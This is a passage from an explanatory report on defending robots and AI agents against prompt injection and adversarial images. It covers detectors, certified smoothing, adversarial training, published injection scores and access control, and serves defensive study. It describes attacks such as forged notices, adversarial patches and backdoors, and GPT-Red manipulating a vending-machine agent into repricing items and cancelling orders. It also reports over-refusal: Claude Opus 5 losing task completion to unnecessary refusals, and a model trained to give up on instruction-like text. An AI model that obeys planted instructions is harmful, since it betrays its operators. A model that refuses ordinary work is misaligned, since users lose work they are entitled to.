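A filter can also log each suspicious text with a photograph, the time and the place, so that staff can take down a hostile notice before the robot passes it again. Several similar notices in a week might mean that someone is testing different wordings. A log can contain many more false alarms than an emergency stop could and still be useful, because staff can review it later.

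An attacker can also easily delay a robot that halts at every alarm. Wang, Li and colleagues found that none of the 41 defences they reviewed protected against attacks on availability. Discarding the suspicious text and continuing with the original order is usually safer, unless the text might be a real warning of danger.

No filter can guarantee that the text it lets through is safe to act on, so the rest of the system has to be safe even when the planner treats the notice as true.

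## Can manipulated images and sounds be detected?

A text filter cannot detect an attack that contains no words. Someone could alter the hospital robot's camera image too slightly for a person to notice, or put a patterned sticker on a door so that the robot's model no longer recognises the door. To detect these attacks, software has to examine the image itself or compare it with other evidence about the same scene.

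### Perturbations, patches and words

A small perturbation changes many pixels slightly and usually relies on fine detail, so a slight blur may destroy it. A patch, such as a printed sticker, changes a small area a lot. It can survive blurring, but it may be detectable because the model's output depends heavily on one odd-looking region.

An image detector can be very good at finding perturbations and still be useless against forged notices. A forged notice consists of ordinary letters that survive blurring, and a sign-reading robot is supposed to act on notices, so the notice's influence on the robot isn't evidence of an attack. A forged notice can also look exactly like a genuine one, in which case an image detector can't tell them apart any more than a text filter can.

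Attacks using sound take the same three forms: a faint alteration hidden in a recording, an obvious burst of noise, and a stranger simply speaking to the robot.

### Blur the image and compare

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) proposed one of the simplest detectors. The model classifies an image, then classifies a simplified copy of it, such as a slightly blurred one. If the two outputs differ by more than a set threshold, the software rejects the image. Blurring an unaltered photograph of a door slightly should make little difference to the model's output, but it may undo an alteration that depends on exact pixel values.

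Suppose the model gives a 90% probability of "door" and 10% of "wall" for the original image, but 20% and 80% for the blurred copy. Each probability changes by 0.7, for a total of 1.4 out of a possible 2, so a threshold of 1 would flag this image.

To detect altered images, Xu and colleagues compared a model's output before and after simplifying each image by reducing the number of colours and by smoothing. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) explains that reducing colours removes small changes to many pixels, while smoothing removes large changes to a few. Together, the two methods caught 98% of altered handwritten digits and 85% of altered photographs, with about 5% false alarms. The 11 kinds of attack in these tests were not designed to evade the detector, and Xu and colleagues did not guarantee that it would stop an attacker who adapted to it. Later that year, *Adversarial Example Defenses*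 reported altered images that the model misclassified in the same way before and after simplification, so the detector raised no alarm.

Software could check sound similarly, by compressing a recording and comparing transcripts of the original and compressed versions. If an alteration depends on fine acoustic detail, its effect might disappear from the compressed version's transcript. The check would miss a stranger's spoken order, because it would appear in both transcripts.

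### Look for unusual activity inside the model

Each layer of a neural network turns an image into a list of numbers, called activations. A detector can record the activations for many clean images and measure how far a new image departs from them. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, d:

d² = (s − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − m)

Here, s is the list of activations for the new image, m is the average for clean images, and Σ describes how much the activations normally vary and which vary together. For a single activation, d is how many standard deviations it is from the average. Other detectors count the clean images with similar activations, or use a second network trained to recognise altered images.

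Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten published detectors, including statistical tests, additional neural networks and methods that blur the input. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even against attackers who did not know about the detector. Attackers who did know defeated all ten. Five detectors made the model no more robust against these attackers, three helped slightly, and two helped only on simple images.

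One detector caught 98.5% of altered images of digits when the attacker was unaware of it. When Carlini and Wagner designed their attack to evade the detector, the attack succeeded every time, with alterations only about 10% larger on average. On small colour photographs, for which its designers had made no claims, the detector wrongly flagged 40% of clean images when it caught 70% of attacks. Carlini and Wagner concluded that researchers had mistaken side effects of particular attacks for properties of all adversarial examples.

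### Check the image against a description

Models that handle both images and text allow another kind of check. A robot's model could describe what the camera shows, and a separate model could score how well the description fits the image. If an alteration makes the first model describe an empty corridor as a staircase, the second may give that description a low score. The check fails if the alteration also makes the second model score the wrong description highly. It also can't detect the forged notice, because "a notice says that Station 101 is closed" accurately describes the image.

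*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) uses a related method, with fixed phrases instead of a generated description. The detector scores an image's similarity to 70 general phrases about animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. It then examines the whole pattern of scores, checking, for example, that related phrases get similar scores and that the pattern changes little when the image is slightly shifted or blurred or its contrast is changed.

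That last check resembles feature squeezing, and it helped most. In one test with a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector caught 74% of altered images using the basic scores, 88% with the stability check added, and 93% with every feature.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far mainly report ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random altered image a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing would achieve 50%. The detector achieved between 91% and almost 100% on the kinds of attack it was trained on, and at least 90% on unfamiliar kinds. When the attacks also targeted the detector, its average fell to 79.3% on one set of images and 83.8% on another. Four older statistical methods averaged between 65% and 75% in the same test.

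These results are more encouraging than those of 2017, but a detector that scores about 80% must either miss many attacks or raise many false alarms. The attacks only changed pixel values or warped the image slightly, and none used a patch or a sign.

### False alarms and delay on a moving machine

The full detector took about 29 milliseconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor, compared with 6 milliseconds for a simple check of the model's confidence. A camera at 30 frames a second delivers a new image every 33 milliseconds, so the detector could only just keep up. A robot's own computer would probably be slower. Dropping the stability check cut the time to 13 milliseconds but removed the most useful feature.

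False alarms are a bigger problem. At 30 frames a second, a 5% false alarm rate produces an average of 1.5 false alarms a second. Even if the software checked only one image per command, at RT-2's rate of one to three commands a second, it would raise a false alarm every 7 to 20 seconds on average. Xu and colleagues suggested that a drone might return to base when it detects an altered image, but at these rates false alarms would keep sending it back soon after takeoff.

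The software could wait for several alarms in a row before reacting, but consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a harmless poster that triggers one alarm will probably trigger the next two. Three consecutive false alarms would therefore probably be more common than the one in 8,000 sets of three frames expected if errors were independent.

It is also unclear how a robot should respond to an alarm. Liu and colleagues point out that an unusual pattern inside the model does not necessarily lead to a dangerous movement, and ask whether high uncertainty should always stop the machine. To answer that, researchers would have to test detectors on robots carrying out tasks, as well as on collections of photographs.

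### Cover up possible patches

Defences against patches try to find the suspicious region or make it irrelevant. *RECLAIM* (2026) uses feedback from the robot model's attention, a measure of which parts of the image influence its output. This makes sense for a patch that draws attention away from the task, but a patch that hides an object might affect attention differently.

Another method covers one part of the image at a time with a blank mask and runs the model on each version, so the software does not need to find the patch. If the masks are large enough and their positions overlap enough, at least one will completely cover any patch up to a certain size, and the patch cannot influence the output for that version. If all the versions produce the same output, the patch has not changed it. If the outputs differ, the software can raise an alarm.

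*CertVLA* (2026) uses covering masks to give vision-language-action models a guarantee against patches and textures of limited size, and tests the method in simulation and on real equipment. The guarantee depends on the size limit. A simple version with 36 mask positions needs 36 runs of the model for each image.

In principle, the same method applies to small signs, because a mask can cover a sign as easily as a patch. But a genuine diversion sign should change the robot's output, so covering it would also produce a disagreement. The software would therefore flag every sign that should affect the robot, and would have the same trouble with useful text as a filter that masks all the words in an image.

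### Randomised smoothing

Most detectors leave open the possibility that a better attack would evade them. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, instead prove that no sufficiently small perturbation can change a classifier's answer. The method, randomised smoothing, has three steps:

1. Make many copies of the image and add different random noise to each.
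2. Classify every copy.
3. Give the most common label as the answer.

A small perturbation shifts this cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the clouds for the original and altered images overlap heavily. If one label wins by a wide margin in the original cloud, it must also win in the altered one. The answer cannot change within a certified radius R:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

σ is the strength of the noise, on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. pA is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and pB is the probability that it gets the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, because 99% of the curve lies below that point.

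If σ is 0.5, pA is 0.99 and pB is 0.01, the calculation is:

R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16

The radius is a distance between images, calculated by squaring the change in each pixel value, adding up the squares and taking the square root. According to Cohen and colleagues, a radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change one pixel by all 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

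The theorem works for any classifier, but it guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is right. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, 49% of answers were both correct and certified at a radius of 0.5, and 37% at a radius of 1.0. The noise also causes mistakes, and the classifier used for the 1.0 radius was right only 57% of the time without any attack.

A newly placed sign is far outside the radius. If it covers 100 by 100 pixels and changes each by half the brightness range, the distance between the new image and the original is √(10,000 × 0.5²), or 50, about 43 times the radius in the example. Using more copies would not raise the radius enough, since at this noise level even 100,000 copies that all got the same label would give a certified radius of only about 2. A radius large enough to cover the sign would also be undesirable, because a model can't read signs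 if its answer never changes when one appears.

Very faint text can fall inside the radius, for instance if it changes 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. Smoothing might therefore help against some barely visible text that an attacker plants in a medical scan. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) applies smoothing to a model that answers questions about medical images, where a delay may matter less than on a moving robot.

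Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph using 100,000 noisy copies. With 100 copies they could get an answer in 0.15 seconds, without calculating a radius, but the software gave no answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker could deliberately create close votes, so a robot that stops whenever the software gives no answer would be easy to delay.

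### Smoothing for models that read and write

A language model can phrase the same answer in many ways, which makes it hard to count votes. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) solve this by having another model sort the answers into groups, such as harmful and harmless. For a robot with a short list of commands, such as "move forward", "stop" and "open gripper", each command can be its own group.

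The researchers tested the method on LLaVA 1.6 with images that might make it answer harmful requests, but they did not test it on a robot. With 100 noisy copies, the certified radius was about half what 10,000 copies would give. Processing 100 copies took 2.8 seconds on four data-centre processors, while 1,000 copies took 38 seconds. At one metre per second, the delivery robot would travel nearly three metres while it waited for the 100-copy result.

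This guarantee covers changes to the image while the typed text stays the same. If an attacker can change both, certifying each separately is not enough. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that two changes can each stay within their own limit and together still change the answer. Their examples include pictures and captions that are harmless separately but hateful together.

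A joint guarantee covers attacks that change both image and text. In a test on a safety filter, it covered image changes up to an average radius of 3.76 when the attacker could also add one token of text. When the attacker could add five or more tokens, which may be only a few words, almost nothing could be certified. The full calculation took about 500 seconds per example, compared with 156 for the image alone. A faster version took 44 seconds but gave weaker guarantees.

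### Compare sensors with each other

A machine with several sensors can check whether their readings agree. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, so a patch that stops the camera's model from recognising a trolley should not remove the trolley from the lidar data. The table shows what different comparisons could reveal.

| Comparison | Could expose | Would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and lidar | An obstacle hidden from the camera's model, or a picture of a corridor on a flat wall | A false notice on a real wall |
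| Camera and map | A room sign in the wrong place, or a false position | A false notice about something the map does not record |
| Microphone and camera | An order that seems to come from an empty room | An order from a real person with no authority |
| Current and earlier images | An obstacle that vanishes, or a repeated old image | A patch present from the start, or a very gradual change |

These comparisons are especially useful against attacks on a single sensor. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *From bits to atoms* that false lidar signals can disrupt obstacle detection and false GPS signals can mislead a machine about its position, and that checking the meaning of the machine's instructions would not detect either attack. In the simulation where false laser-scanner readings controlled the robot's movement in every run, a camera might have shown that the directions reported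 as blocked were clear.

Disagreement does not prove an attack. Feng and colleagues point out that a hostile laser pulse and a chance reflection can cause the same error. Disagreement can also arise because a map is out of date or a speaker is just outside the camera's view. A hospital robot that stopped for every disagreement might spend much of its day stopped because of shiny floors and moved furniture.

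Agreement between sensors does not prove that they are right. Two cameras can have the same patch in view, and clear glass can mislead both a camera and a lidar. If the sensor readings travel over the same network, an intruder could forge a consistent set. Liu and colleagues warn that even a perfect plan checker gives false reassurance when the facts it relies on are forged. They recommend recording where each fact came from, so that the system can check whether two pieces of evidence are independent.

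The forged notice in the hospital passes nearly all of these comparisons. The lidar detects a flat wall, the map shows that both stations exist, and the sensors agree because the notice is physically there.

### Compare images and movements over time

Earlier images, joint positions and movements can also help reveal manipulation. If the robot's arm has moved but the camera image hasn't changed, the image is probably old. *ActFovea* (2026) describes a monitor that checks each short sequence of movements against recent images, joint positions and actions before the robot carries it out. The monitor leaves the vision-language-action model unchanged.

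The researchers considered three disturbances: a fixed pattern that appears over part of the camera image, an old frame that keeps repeating while the robot moves, and a gradual drift in the planned movements. The pattern appeared only after an initial period with clean images. If a patch is in view when the robot starts, the monitor may have no clean history for comparison. The monitor also cannot protect against changes an attacker makes to the commands after the check.

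Detection speed matters because an attack can have lasting effects. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) reports that vision-language-action models can continue to behave wrongly after the patch has gone. For example, a robot's arm may already be in a position that the model rarely encountered in training. A detector that needs several frames to react might therefore remove the patch too late to restore the robot's normal behaviour.

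### From one image to a whole journey

A certificate for one image covers one decision, while a delivery may involve thousands. If each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, a run of 1,000 decisions could contain one wrong certificate on average. This is fairly easy to fix by limiting each certificate's chance of error to one in a million, which keeps the chance of any wrong certificate in the run to 0.1%. When every noisy copy of an image gets the same label, the stricter limit only doubles the number of copies needed to certify the same radius.

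A robot's journey is harder to guarantee when some of its decisions lack certificates. If the robot chooses from a fixed list of commands, and certificates show that an attacker cannot change any of its choices, then the attacker cannot change the journey either. But one uncertified decision could send the robot down a different corridor, where the camera images differ from those on the planned route. If 99% of decisions had certificates and the missing certificates were independent of each other, only 37% of 100-step journeys would be certified at every step.

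Smooth movements may have no fixed list of commands, so a guarantee has to allow small changes. A one-millimetre error in a single command may be harmless, but 200 such errors in the same direction add up to 20 centimetres. Liu and colleagues therefore call for guarantees that cover the risk accumulated over the whole trajectory.

Some defences now cover whole runs. Policy smoothing, which *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) builds on, adds noise to every observation and gives a lower bound on the expected total reward over a run. The bound is useful for comparing controllers, but a controller with a high average reward can still collide in a few runs. *CertVLA* extends its masks from single decisions to complete runs.

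*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) instead estimates the full set of actions that a camera-driven controller could take under a range of disturbances. An engineer could then check whether any of those actions would cause a collision. This is closer to what a safety engineer needs than a guarantee about labels, but it covers only the chosen range of disturbances, and a new sign on the wall may well fall outside it.

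## Can a model be trained to resist hostile inputs?

Developers can show a model attacks during training and reward it for completing the original task anyway. For the hospital robot, they might train the planner on thousands of forged notices and reward it for plans that still lead to Station 101. This teaches the planner not to treat the words in a notice as a new order, whereas a filter would block the notice before the planner read it.

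### Training on the worst input

Ordinary training adjusts a model to do well on typical examples. Adversarial training adjusts it to do well on the worst version of each example that an attacker could produce. Researchers first tried this on small image classifiers. In mathematical form, the aim is to choose weights w that minimise:

average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in A(x) of L(f(x′; w), y) ]

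- w stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.
- x is an ordinary input and y is the right output for it, such as a delivery order and a plan that leads to Station 101.
- A(x) is the set of altered inputs that the attacker may produce from x. It might contain the same order with any notice of up to 50 words in view.
- f(x′; w) is the model's output for the altered input x′.
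- L is the loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from y.

For each example, the attacker picks the x′ with the highest loss. The trainer then looks for weights that minimise the average of these losses, so researchers call this a min-max problem.

Suppose one set of weights gives a loss of 0.1 with no notice in view, 0.2 with one forged notice and 4.0 with another. A second set gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Ordinary training would select the first set, because it doesn't include the forged notices. Adversarial training minimises the worst loss, so it would select the second set, where that loss is 0.7 instead of 4.0. The robot would then perform slightly worse when nobody attacks it, which is a common trade-off in practice.

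Nobody can solve the attacker's half of the problem exactly for text. A trainer can calculate which way to push each pixel in an image because pixels can change by tiny amounts, but words can't, so searching for an attack is much slower. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the fastest methods of this kind need about a minute of processor time per training example. The team instead used a language model as the attacker, with up to 240 attempts on each example. Training an 8-billion-parameter model this way took 18 hours on 16 data-centre processors.

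Training therefore minimises the loss on the worst input that the search finds, which may not be the worst that exists. It may give the model no protection against inputs outside A(x). For example, a robot trained to resist only forged notices might still obey a stranger's spoken commands.

### Whose instructions come first

The trainer also has to decide the right output when two instructions conflict. In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed a general answer called the instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by their source. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) lists the sources as the system, the developer, the user and the tools. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) reports that the 2024 training taught models to follow lower-ranked requests that fit the higher-ranked ones and ignore those that conflict.

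Guo and colleagues give three reasons why this is hard to train: a model may break the hierarchy simply because it is bad at following instructions, some conflicts are subtle, and a model can score well by refusing too much. Their training set is meant to avoid these problems, and a program can check the answers. After GPT-5-Mini was trained on it, the model's average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%.

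The operator's order to the delivery robot would outrank anything written on a wall, so the robot should ignore a notice telling it to go to Station 103. The ranking helps less with a notice that only reports a closure.

A hierarchy also needs a way to show the model where each piece of text came from. StruQ, short for structured queries, puts untrusted data in its own slot in the input, with reserved separators around it. The software that assembles the input keeps real separators out of the data, but an attacker can still type an imitation that the model might accept. StruQ also trains the model to answer the user's request and ignore any instructions in the data slot.

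### One training pair

StruQ's training examples contained only the right answer. *SecAlign* (2024) added a wrong answer to each example and trained the model to prefer the right one. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) refined this method for agents.

Chen and colleagues give a harmless example of such a pair. A user asks for a program that finds all the prime numbers in a range. The data slot gives the range, 4 to 20, but also contains a planted request for an anagram of "fire". The preferred response is the program, and the rejected response is the anagram, "rife".

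The original, undefended model generates both responses, so no people have to write them. It produces the preferred response from a copy of the input without the planted request, and the rejected response from the planted request alone. Meta-SecAlign also varies where the planted text appears, so that the model can't learn to ignore only the end of a document.

Training then minimises this loss:

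loss = −log σ(m)

m = β × [ log( p(good | attacked) / p₀(good | z) ) − log( p(bad | attacked) / p₀(bad | z) ) ]

p(good | attacked) is the probability that the model in training gives the preferred response to the attacked input, and p₀ is the same probability for the original model, given an input z. The constant β sets the scale, and σ turns m into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, compared with the original model.

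Meta-SecAlign uses the attacked input for z. Chen and colleagues argue that this is a mistake because it ties the new model to the original's behaviour under attack, which the training should change. Their own loss, SecPO, uses the clean input for z, so the new model is held to the original's behaviour without an attack.

The difference matters most for attacks that work well on the original model. A pair has less effect on training as m rises. Suppose m has reached 3 under Meta-SecAlign's loss. The pair then has only about 5% of its maximum effect on training. If the planted text had strongly shifted the original model towards the bad response, m for the same pair might still be −4.5 under SecPO, which gives it 99% of its maximum effect. SecPO therefore keeps training the model on the pair after Meta-SecAlign's loss has almost stopped doing so.

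Chen and colleagues tested both recipes on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. The first three rows of the table give attack success rates.

| Test | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO with stronger training attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks on text tasks | 98.9% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| Adaptive attacks on text tasks, up to 800 attempts | 100.0% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Adaptive attacks on a software agent, up to 800 attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
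| Ordinary agent tasks completed | 71.7% | 76.7% | 71.7% |

Meta-SecAlign looked almost as good as SecPO against fixed attacks but gave very little protection against adaptive ones. Both changes in SecPO helped. Stronger training attacks with the old loss cut the attack success rate on text tasks from 93.7% to 60.9%, and the new loss cut it further to 13.3%.

The agent results are encouraging because the training examples contained only ordinary requests and documents, with no agents or tools. Some of what the model learned evidently carries over to new kinds of task.

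### Automated attackers at the large laboratories

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained an attacker model together with the models it attacked. The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The attacker earned a reward when a permitted attack worked. The defenders earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task, so they could not do well by refusing everything. As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped working and the attacker had to find new ones.

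In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training it against many defenders with different weaknesses produced more varied attacks. The final run used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on one of its main models.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a summary of the project, reports that the resulting attacker found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. It also manipulated an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulated copy, it made the agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

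OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a repeat of the test scenarios, GPT-Red's attempts succeeded less than 4% of the time. GPT-5.6 also resisted 95.9% of attacks from one class, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary capabilities.

GPT-5.6 did less well on harder tests. Wallace and colleagues excluded from its training some of the strongest attacks, entire datasets and one entire domain, software development. The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these attacks, though some of the failures were grading errors. A robot would face both images and attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, and Wallace and colleagues note that GPT-Red has had less training on these.

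### More attacks, or more kinds of attack?

A large collection of successful attacks may just repeat the same few tricks. In *PIPETTE* (November 2026), He, Wang and colleagues tested how this affects training. They ran two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small models on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

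The researchers then trained fresh copies of the models on each collection, either by reinforcement learning or by having them imitate correct behaviour. They tested the trained models on 40 new tasks with three unfamiliar attacks. The table shows the success rate of whichever attack worked best.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
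| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% |

The tool that found more attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four cases. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026), Help Net Security's report on the study, says that agents trained on the larger set of attacks were easier to hijack, meaning easier than agents trained on the smaller set, not than untrained ones. Zorz adds that the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded against an unprotected Qwen3-4B on them.

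The evidence that a bigger collection can do harm is fairly weak. Only the top row shows a large gap, 19 hijacked tasks against 11, and the other gaps are one or two tasks each. The two collections for Llama-8B were nearly the same size (1,783 and 1,671 attacks), so only the Qwen3-4B results really test the effect of size, and there the two training methods gave opposite results.

The case for variety is stronger. He and colleagues sorted the attacks by technique, ignoring differences in wording, and found that both tools produced few new techniques after the early stages. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but rewording an old attack can be enough to satisfy them. *AutoPI* (2026) makes the same criticism of diversity measures that compare wording.

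PIPETTE, He and colleagues' own tool, receives an extra reward for a working attack that uses a new technique. It collected the most attacks of the three tools, 8,299 for Qwen3-4B, and produced the strongest defence in all four cases, with worst attack success rates of 2.5–20%. A large set of attacks is therefore not a problem if the attacks are varied. A hospital would probably gain more from 500 notices that try to mislead the robot in different ways than from 10,000 versions of the same diversion.

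Some of the training behind the low rates in the table also made models much worse at ordinary tasks. Llama-8B completed 40% of these tasks before training but only 15% after imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks, probably because it learned to give up whenever a document contained something like an instruction. PIPETTE's full training method avoids this by teaching the model to check whether each action serves the user's request, and by giving feedback on individual words of its output instead of one mark for the whole task. With this method, Llama-8B completed 41% of ordinary tasks, and Qwen3-4B completed 65%, up from 62%.

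### What the published scores mean

Anthropic and OpenAI now publish prompt injection scores for their models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and the consultancy Digital Applied (2026) report figures from Anthropic's system cards, the safety documents released with new models. All the models in the table date from mid-2026 and already have successors.

| Model | Test | Scenarios or attempts | Attack success rate | Source |
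|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browsing | 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan | 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Fable 5 | Programming, adaptive attacks | 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct injections by GPT-Red | Average over all attempts | 0.05% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 | Indirect injections by GPT-Red | Average over all attempts | Below 4% | Wallace and colleagues |

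Google has also reported progress. Chen and colleagues do not believe the problem is solved, but they say recent posts, including Google's October 2026 announcement of Gemini 4 Carbon, may give readers that impression.

These numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the laboratories, partly because they cover different numbers of attempts. A 0.05% success rate per attempt can't be compared directly with 2.0% after 15 attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 0.05% chance on each would have about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts.

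The setting matters even more. VentureBeat reported that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted programming environment. When it operated a computer through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% within 200 attempts. A robot's camera view is probably more like the graphical interface than the programming environment, but neither test involved a robot.

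Some scores also include defences outside the model. In a browser test by Anthropic, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone and 1.4% of the time with extra safeguards. Someone who connects the model to a robot without those safeguards would get the 8.0% rate at best.

Finally, an automated attacker may be more effective against the models it was trained against. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) advises caution in comparing models on one of Gray Swan's tests because the firm trained its attacker against Claude models. GPT-5.6 has an advantage when tested with GPT-Red because OpenAI had already trained it on GPT-Red's attacks.

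A model can also score well on injection tests while losing usefulness. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0% of a set of ordinary tasks in which an agent has to act on what it finds along the way, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5. They attribute much of the shortfall to unnecessary refusals.

### Images and robot movements

Trainers can apply the min-max method to the vision encoder, which turns images into vectors. They look for the small changes to an image that shift its vectors the most, then adjust the encoder so that the altered image produces nearly the same vectors as the clean one. The rest of the model can stay unchanged. Like SecPO, this method uses the original model's behaviour on clean input as its standard. Training the encoder this way should help against faint alterations, but not against a readable sign.

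Training a model on text attacks may protect it more against instructions on signs. Chen and colleagues tested a defended Qwen model, which had seen no image attacks in training, on images with instructions written on them. An adaptive attacker with up to 1,600 attempts never achieved any of three goals, such as making the model reveal private information. The attacker succeeded 77–100% of the time against the undefended model and Meta-SecAlign. The defended model correctly answered 95.2% of questions about ordinary document images, down from 96.0% before the defensive training.

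That result is impressive, but it depends on a label marking the image as untrusted. Chen and colleagues trained their model to disregard planted instructions altogether, so a robot trained this way might ignore genuine diversions too. They call it an open problem to teach a model to follow instructions in data only when they are consistent with the user's request. The images were also digital files, so the tests did not involve distance, glare or a moving camera.

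Vision-language-action models need training on movements as well as words. RobustVLA trains such a model to keep its actions steady when images, instructions or movements are disturbed. SafeVLA uses reinforcement learning with a limit on unsafe behaviour, such as knocking over fragile objects. It reports far fewer safety violations in simulation without a loss of task success. A robot that avoids breaking things is valuable whoever gives the orders, but a limit on breakage would not stop it from making a delivery to the wrong ward.

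### What training can do for a machine

A strong argument for training is that it can defend a model without slowing it down. Meta-SecAlign, for example, adds no computation after training. This advantage shrinks if the training teaches the model to write out its reasoning before each action, as PIPETTE's does.

Training can also protect many tasks at once, whereas a filter or a rule usually has to suit a particular kind of input. It can make attacks more expensive too. In Chen and colleagues' tests on software agents, the average cost of the attacks that succeeded rose from $5.92 to $34.90 after training. That increase might deter someone sending thousands of emails, but not someone with a reason to attack one hospital.

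The hospital may not be able to do the training itself. The developers of Claude, GPT and Gemini keep the weights private, so a customer depends on the developer's training, and a new version may behave differently. With an open model, the hospital's supplier could add its own examples to the training. Chen and colleagues trained the 27-billion-parameter model in seven hours on eight data-centre processors by reusing attacks from the smaller model's training. A compressed version runs on a single high-end consumer graphics card.

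Open weights have drawbacks too, since an attacker can download the same model and study it. An attacker could also tamper with the training data. Liu and colleagues describe backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants during training and later triggers with a phrase or an object in front of the camera. A supplier who downloads a set of training attacks therefore needs to know who made it.

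Even a well-trained model remains vulnerable to some attacks, and training can't guarantee that it will resist attacks nobody has tried. Chen and colleagues found that many of the attacks that still succeeded against their model presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In 75 of 140 successful attacks on one benchmark, the agent also finished the user's task, so the user might not notice anything wrong. The researchers expect future attackers to rely more on false information, which can mislead an agent without giving it any instructions.

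The forged closure notice is an attack of this kind. A genuine notice could look identical, so neither obeying it nor ignoring it would be a good preferred response in a training pair. Trainers could instead reward the planner for checking with the dispatch system. The robot would then depend on the planner to make this check, unless other software prevents the planner from changing the destination on its own.

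## How can access control limit what a deceived model can do?

A hospital can assume that someone will eventually deceive the robot's planner, and limit what the planner can do when that happens. Access control determines who may do what in a system. If the planner isn't allowed to change a destination, a forged notice may still change its output, but the package won't go to Station 103. Chepuri and Srivastava's defence applies this principle by letting the model propose any action but allowing only a person or system with a verified identity to authorise one.

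### Roles and permissions

Role-based access control grants each role a fixed set of permitted functions. A hospital might use these rules for its delivery robot:

| Function | Operator | Supervisor | Maintenance engineer | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propose a route | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Set or change a destination | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Send the robot into a restricted room | No | Yes | No | No |
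| Record video | No | Yes | No | No |
| Change the speed limit | No | No | With a supervisor's approval | No |
| Stop the robot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The model has its own role, with fewer permissions than any of the people. When it tries to set a new destination, the software checks the model's permissions and refuses, even though the model is working on an operator's order. A simpler design would run the whole robot with the operator's permissions, but that would make the model a confused deputy, the kind of program David C warns about. Whoever wrote the notice has no permissions, but the model would carry out their instructions using the operator's.

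Role checks alone are too coarse, because an operator may send packages to any station and the operator's role doesn't show whether this package should go to Station 103. Under the principle of least privilege, which the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975, a program should get only the permissions its current job needs. For one delivery, those permissions might cover one package, one corridor and one station, and expire when the job ends.

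The component that enforces these permissions must be trustworthy. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) takes its requirements for this component from a 1972 study for the US Air Force. The component must check every action, resist tampering and be small enough for engineers to verify. A language model is too large for engineers to verify, so ordinary software should decide which actions to allow.

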